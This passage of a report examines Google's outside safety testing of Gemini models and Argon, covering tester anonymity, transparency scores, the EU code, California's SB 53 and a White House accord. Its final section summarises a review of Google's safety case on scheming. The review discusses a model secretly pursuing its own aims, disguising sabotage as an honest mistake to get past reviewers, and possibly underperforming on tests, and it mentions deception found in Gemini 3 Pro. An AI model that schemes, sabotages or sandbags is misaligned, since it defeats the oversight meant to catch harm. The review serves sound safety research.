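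Google's experts also decided how serious the findings were. Commenting on Argon's safety report, thezvi writes that AI companies increasingly run a variety of tests and then make one overall judgment. He thinks this works in a company with a strong safety culture and "utterly fails" in one without it, and he considers the leading companies' decisions reasonable so far. Google's severity ratings may be just as reasonable, but outsiders can't compare them with the ratings the testers would have given.

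### Why the names matter

Critics such as PauseAI UK want Google to name the testers of every model. The best argument for this is that nobody can ask an unidentified tester whether Google's summary of its findings is fair. The tester could still come forward if its contract allowed, but readers learn nothing if it stays silent. If Google had written that Apollo found the deception in Gemini 3 Pro, and Apollo hadn't objected within a year, readers could have taken its silence as weak evidence that the summary was accurate.

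Knowing testers' names also helps readers look for conflicts of interest. OpenAI named nine outside testers of GPT-5. One was Microsoft's AI Red Team, whose findings readers can treat with more caution because Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI. The Chinese developer Z.ai named an academy that answers to a government ministry.

Google has given readers one chance to judge a tester's independence, in Panoplia Laboratories' biology trial. Google disclosed that the Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the trial, so it wasn't financially independent of the industry. Readers can't check the funding of whoever rated Gemini 3 Pro's potential for nuclear misuse "moderate".

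Security is a good reason for Google to keep the testers' names secret while the tests are running. A firm with early access to a powerful model is an attractive target for hackers, and a small firm is probably easier to break into than Google. This reason is much weaker once the tests are over and Google has closed the testers' accounts. Google has already named three of the firms but hasn't published which firm tested what, and that information would help a hacker very little.

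Some testers may want anonymity, for example because their staff also work on classified subjects. Google could respect this by naming the others and stating that one group had asked not to be named.

### How outside graders scored Google

Three of the Transparency Index's questions concern outside testers. Google scored zero on all of them:

| Question | What Google disclosed | What it left out |
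|---|---|---|
| Does the developer give anyone special access? | Testers get early access and can turn safety filters down or off | How many users from universities, companies, non-profits and governments had such access |
| Which outsiders evaluated the model before release? | The testers' fields, pay and methods, and how Google handled their findings | The testers' names |
| Whom did the developer hire to evaluate risks? | It hired outside testers | How many of each kind |

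The last zero is the hardest to defend. The graders would have given Google the point for simple counts, such as two non-profits and five independent contractors, and it's hard to see how those could endanger anyone. Google answered, "we do not disclose exact numbers," and didn't explain why.

To earn the index's point for pre-release evaluation, a developer has to name its outside testers, disclose whether there was any payment, and give the terms, such as who controls the release of the results. Google disclosed the payment, but its answer doesn't include the three names it had given TIME four months before the index came out.

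The index measures disclosure, not independence. A developer could earn the point for pre-release evaluation by stating that no outsider had tested its model. Google's testing may therefore be better than that of some companies with higher scores.

Google's answers help with the dispute over when Gemini 2.5 Pro was tested. Google says that outside groups get access before a model is "generally available", which would also be true of a test that began after the public release in March.

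The Future of Life Institute describes each company's outside testing but does not score the entries individually. Its descriptions put Google in the middle of the group. In their entries, OpenAI named nine testers, Anthropic two, Z.ai one, and Google and xAI none. The institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

### What the written standards require

Five texts contain promises or rules about outsiders that apply to Google:

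| Text | Is it binding on Google? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | No, but Google signed | Explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing risks |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | No, but Google said that month that it would sign | Use independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Yes | Disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators took part |
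| Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | Google's own policy | Involve outsiders "where required or appropriate" |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No, but Google signed | Use an outside auditor |

#### The EU code

The EU's code has the strongest requirement. Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 of its safety chapter, as the Future of Life Institute summarises them, require companies that sign the code to ensure that qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks. A company is exempt if it has already shown that the model is comparably safe, or if it can't find suitable evaluators after a reasonable effort.

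The evaluators must also receive adequate access, information, time and resources. The code's examples of access include a model's activations and its versions with the fewest safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro predates the code, and Google's terms for testing it fell short of those examples. Google published too little about testers' access to Gemini 3 Pro for outsiders to judge whether that access was adequate.

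The EU's AI Office is in a better position than the public to judge the testers' independence. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice send the office a full report on each model, but they have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

In Argon's safety report, Google titled its main section on this work "Independent External Safety Testing". The equivalent heading for Gemini 3 Pro was "External Safety Testing". The new title resembles the code's phrase "independent external evaluators", so Google may have had the code in mind, but the change doesn't show that the testers had better terms.

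#### California's law

SB 53 is binding but requires less. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of how far third-party evaluators were involved. It doesn't have to use any, or name the ones it used. It may also withhold trade secrets and details that would endanger security. The law took effect after Gemini 3 Pro came out, but Google's phrase "third party evaluator(s)", with a sentence on what they did, might well have satisfied it.

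The law also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If Google uses the FSF as its framework under the law, California could in principle take action when Google violates it. But it is hard to find a commitment to outside testing in the FSF that is specific enough for Google to violate.

#### Google's own framework

Google told Stanford CRFM in 2025 that it involved external parties "where appropriate". It changed this to "where required or appropriate" in its current framework, acknowledging that others may now oblige it to bring in outsiders.

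The framework's wording on what Google will tell governments is just as cautious. Google "aims" to share relevant information if a model reaches a CCL and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. The information may include evaluation results, and Google can require confidentiality. If Argon reached a CCL but Google considered its safeguards adequate, Google wouldn't have to share anything under this clause.

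Google also reviews the framework and its own compliance with it at least once a year, and reports the results to its own governance bodies. It doesn't promise to publish these reviews or to let an outsider carry them out.

#### The White House accord

The heads of six companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026, and the Hindustan Times lists Google among the companies. The Standard reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended the White House signing, and describes the accord as a voluntary pledge by the companies to police their own systems. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

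Google announced Argon the next day, so an auditor appointed under the accord could hardly have influenced that first release. An auditor also does a different job from a tester, and would probably check whether Google follows its own procedures rather than whether Argon can plan a cyberattack. That could be very useful, because an auditor with access to Google's systems could confirm that logging was off during a test, which a tester has to take on trust. The auditor's independence would raise the same questions as the testers' independence, including who chooses and pays it and whether anyone outside Google can read its report.

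### What reviewers can establish from public documents

Outsiders can check some of Google's safety reasoning without a contract or special access. Barrett and colleagues did so with Google's safety case on scheming, a structured argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. Google clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

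Google argues that such harm requires both basic situational awareness and expert stealth, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them.

The reviewers argued against the first half by citing two cases in which one bad change got past the ordinary controls and caused severe harm without any stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

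These were accidents, so they don't prove that a model could cause similar damage on purpose without anyone noticing that it was deliberate. But a deliberately harmful change could look like an honest mistake. The model would need to fool its reviewers only once, which might take much less skill than hiding sabotage over a long period. The examples therefore weaken Google's premise but don't refute it.

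On the second half, the reviewers found moderate support for the claim that the model did poorly on Google's stealth tasks, but only weak support for Google's conclusion that it lacked such stealth in real use. They took a similar view of the situational awareness tests. They also noted that Google hadn't shown that the model was trying its best.

Other problems came from gaps in what Google had published:

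- Google didn't define "severe harm". The reviewers had to supply their own definition, which was losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident.
- The case covers "internal deployment", but Google didn't specify whether this meant a few research teams or the whole company, which has about 185,000 employees.
- Google didn't make clear whether "the model" included tools, long-term memory and guardrails.
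- The reviewers couldn't tell whether Google had used the safety case to decide on releasing Gemini 2.5 or had written it only as research.

The last gap limits what this kind of review can achieve. Outsiders can show that an argument is weak, but doing so matters much less if Google based its decision on something else that they haven't seen.

Barrett and colleagues deliberately set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the bias of people who write a safety case for their own product. They also praised Google for publishing the argument and its tests, and said the gaps reflected the state of the whole field.

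They asked developers to explain what a safety case is for, which decisions depend on it, and which parts the developer considers weakest. They also wanted developers to analyse how harm could occur and state what model behaviour would invalidate the case. Where some evidence must stay secret, they proposed that the developer disclose that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, if possible, show it to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions.

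Three months is too long to wait for a review before a release, but the whole review took about four person-months of work, which six people working full-time could do in roughly three weeks. That would fit within the longest access window Google gave a tester of Gemini 2.5 Pro, though reviewers would need the safety case at the start, and any exchange with Google would add time.
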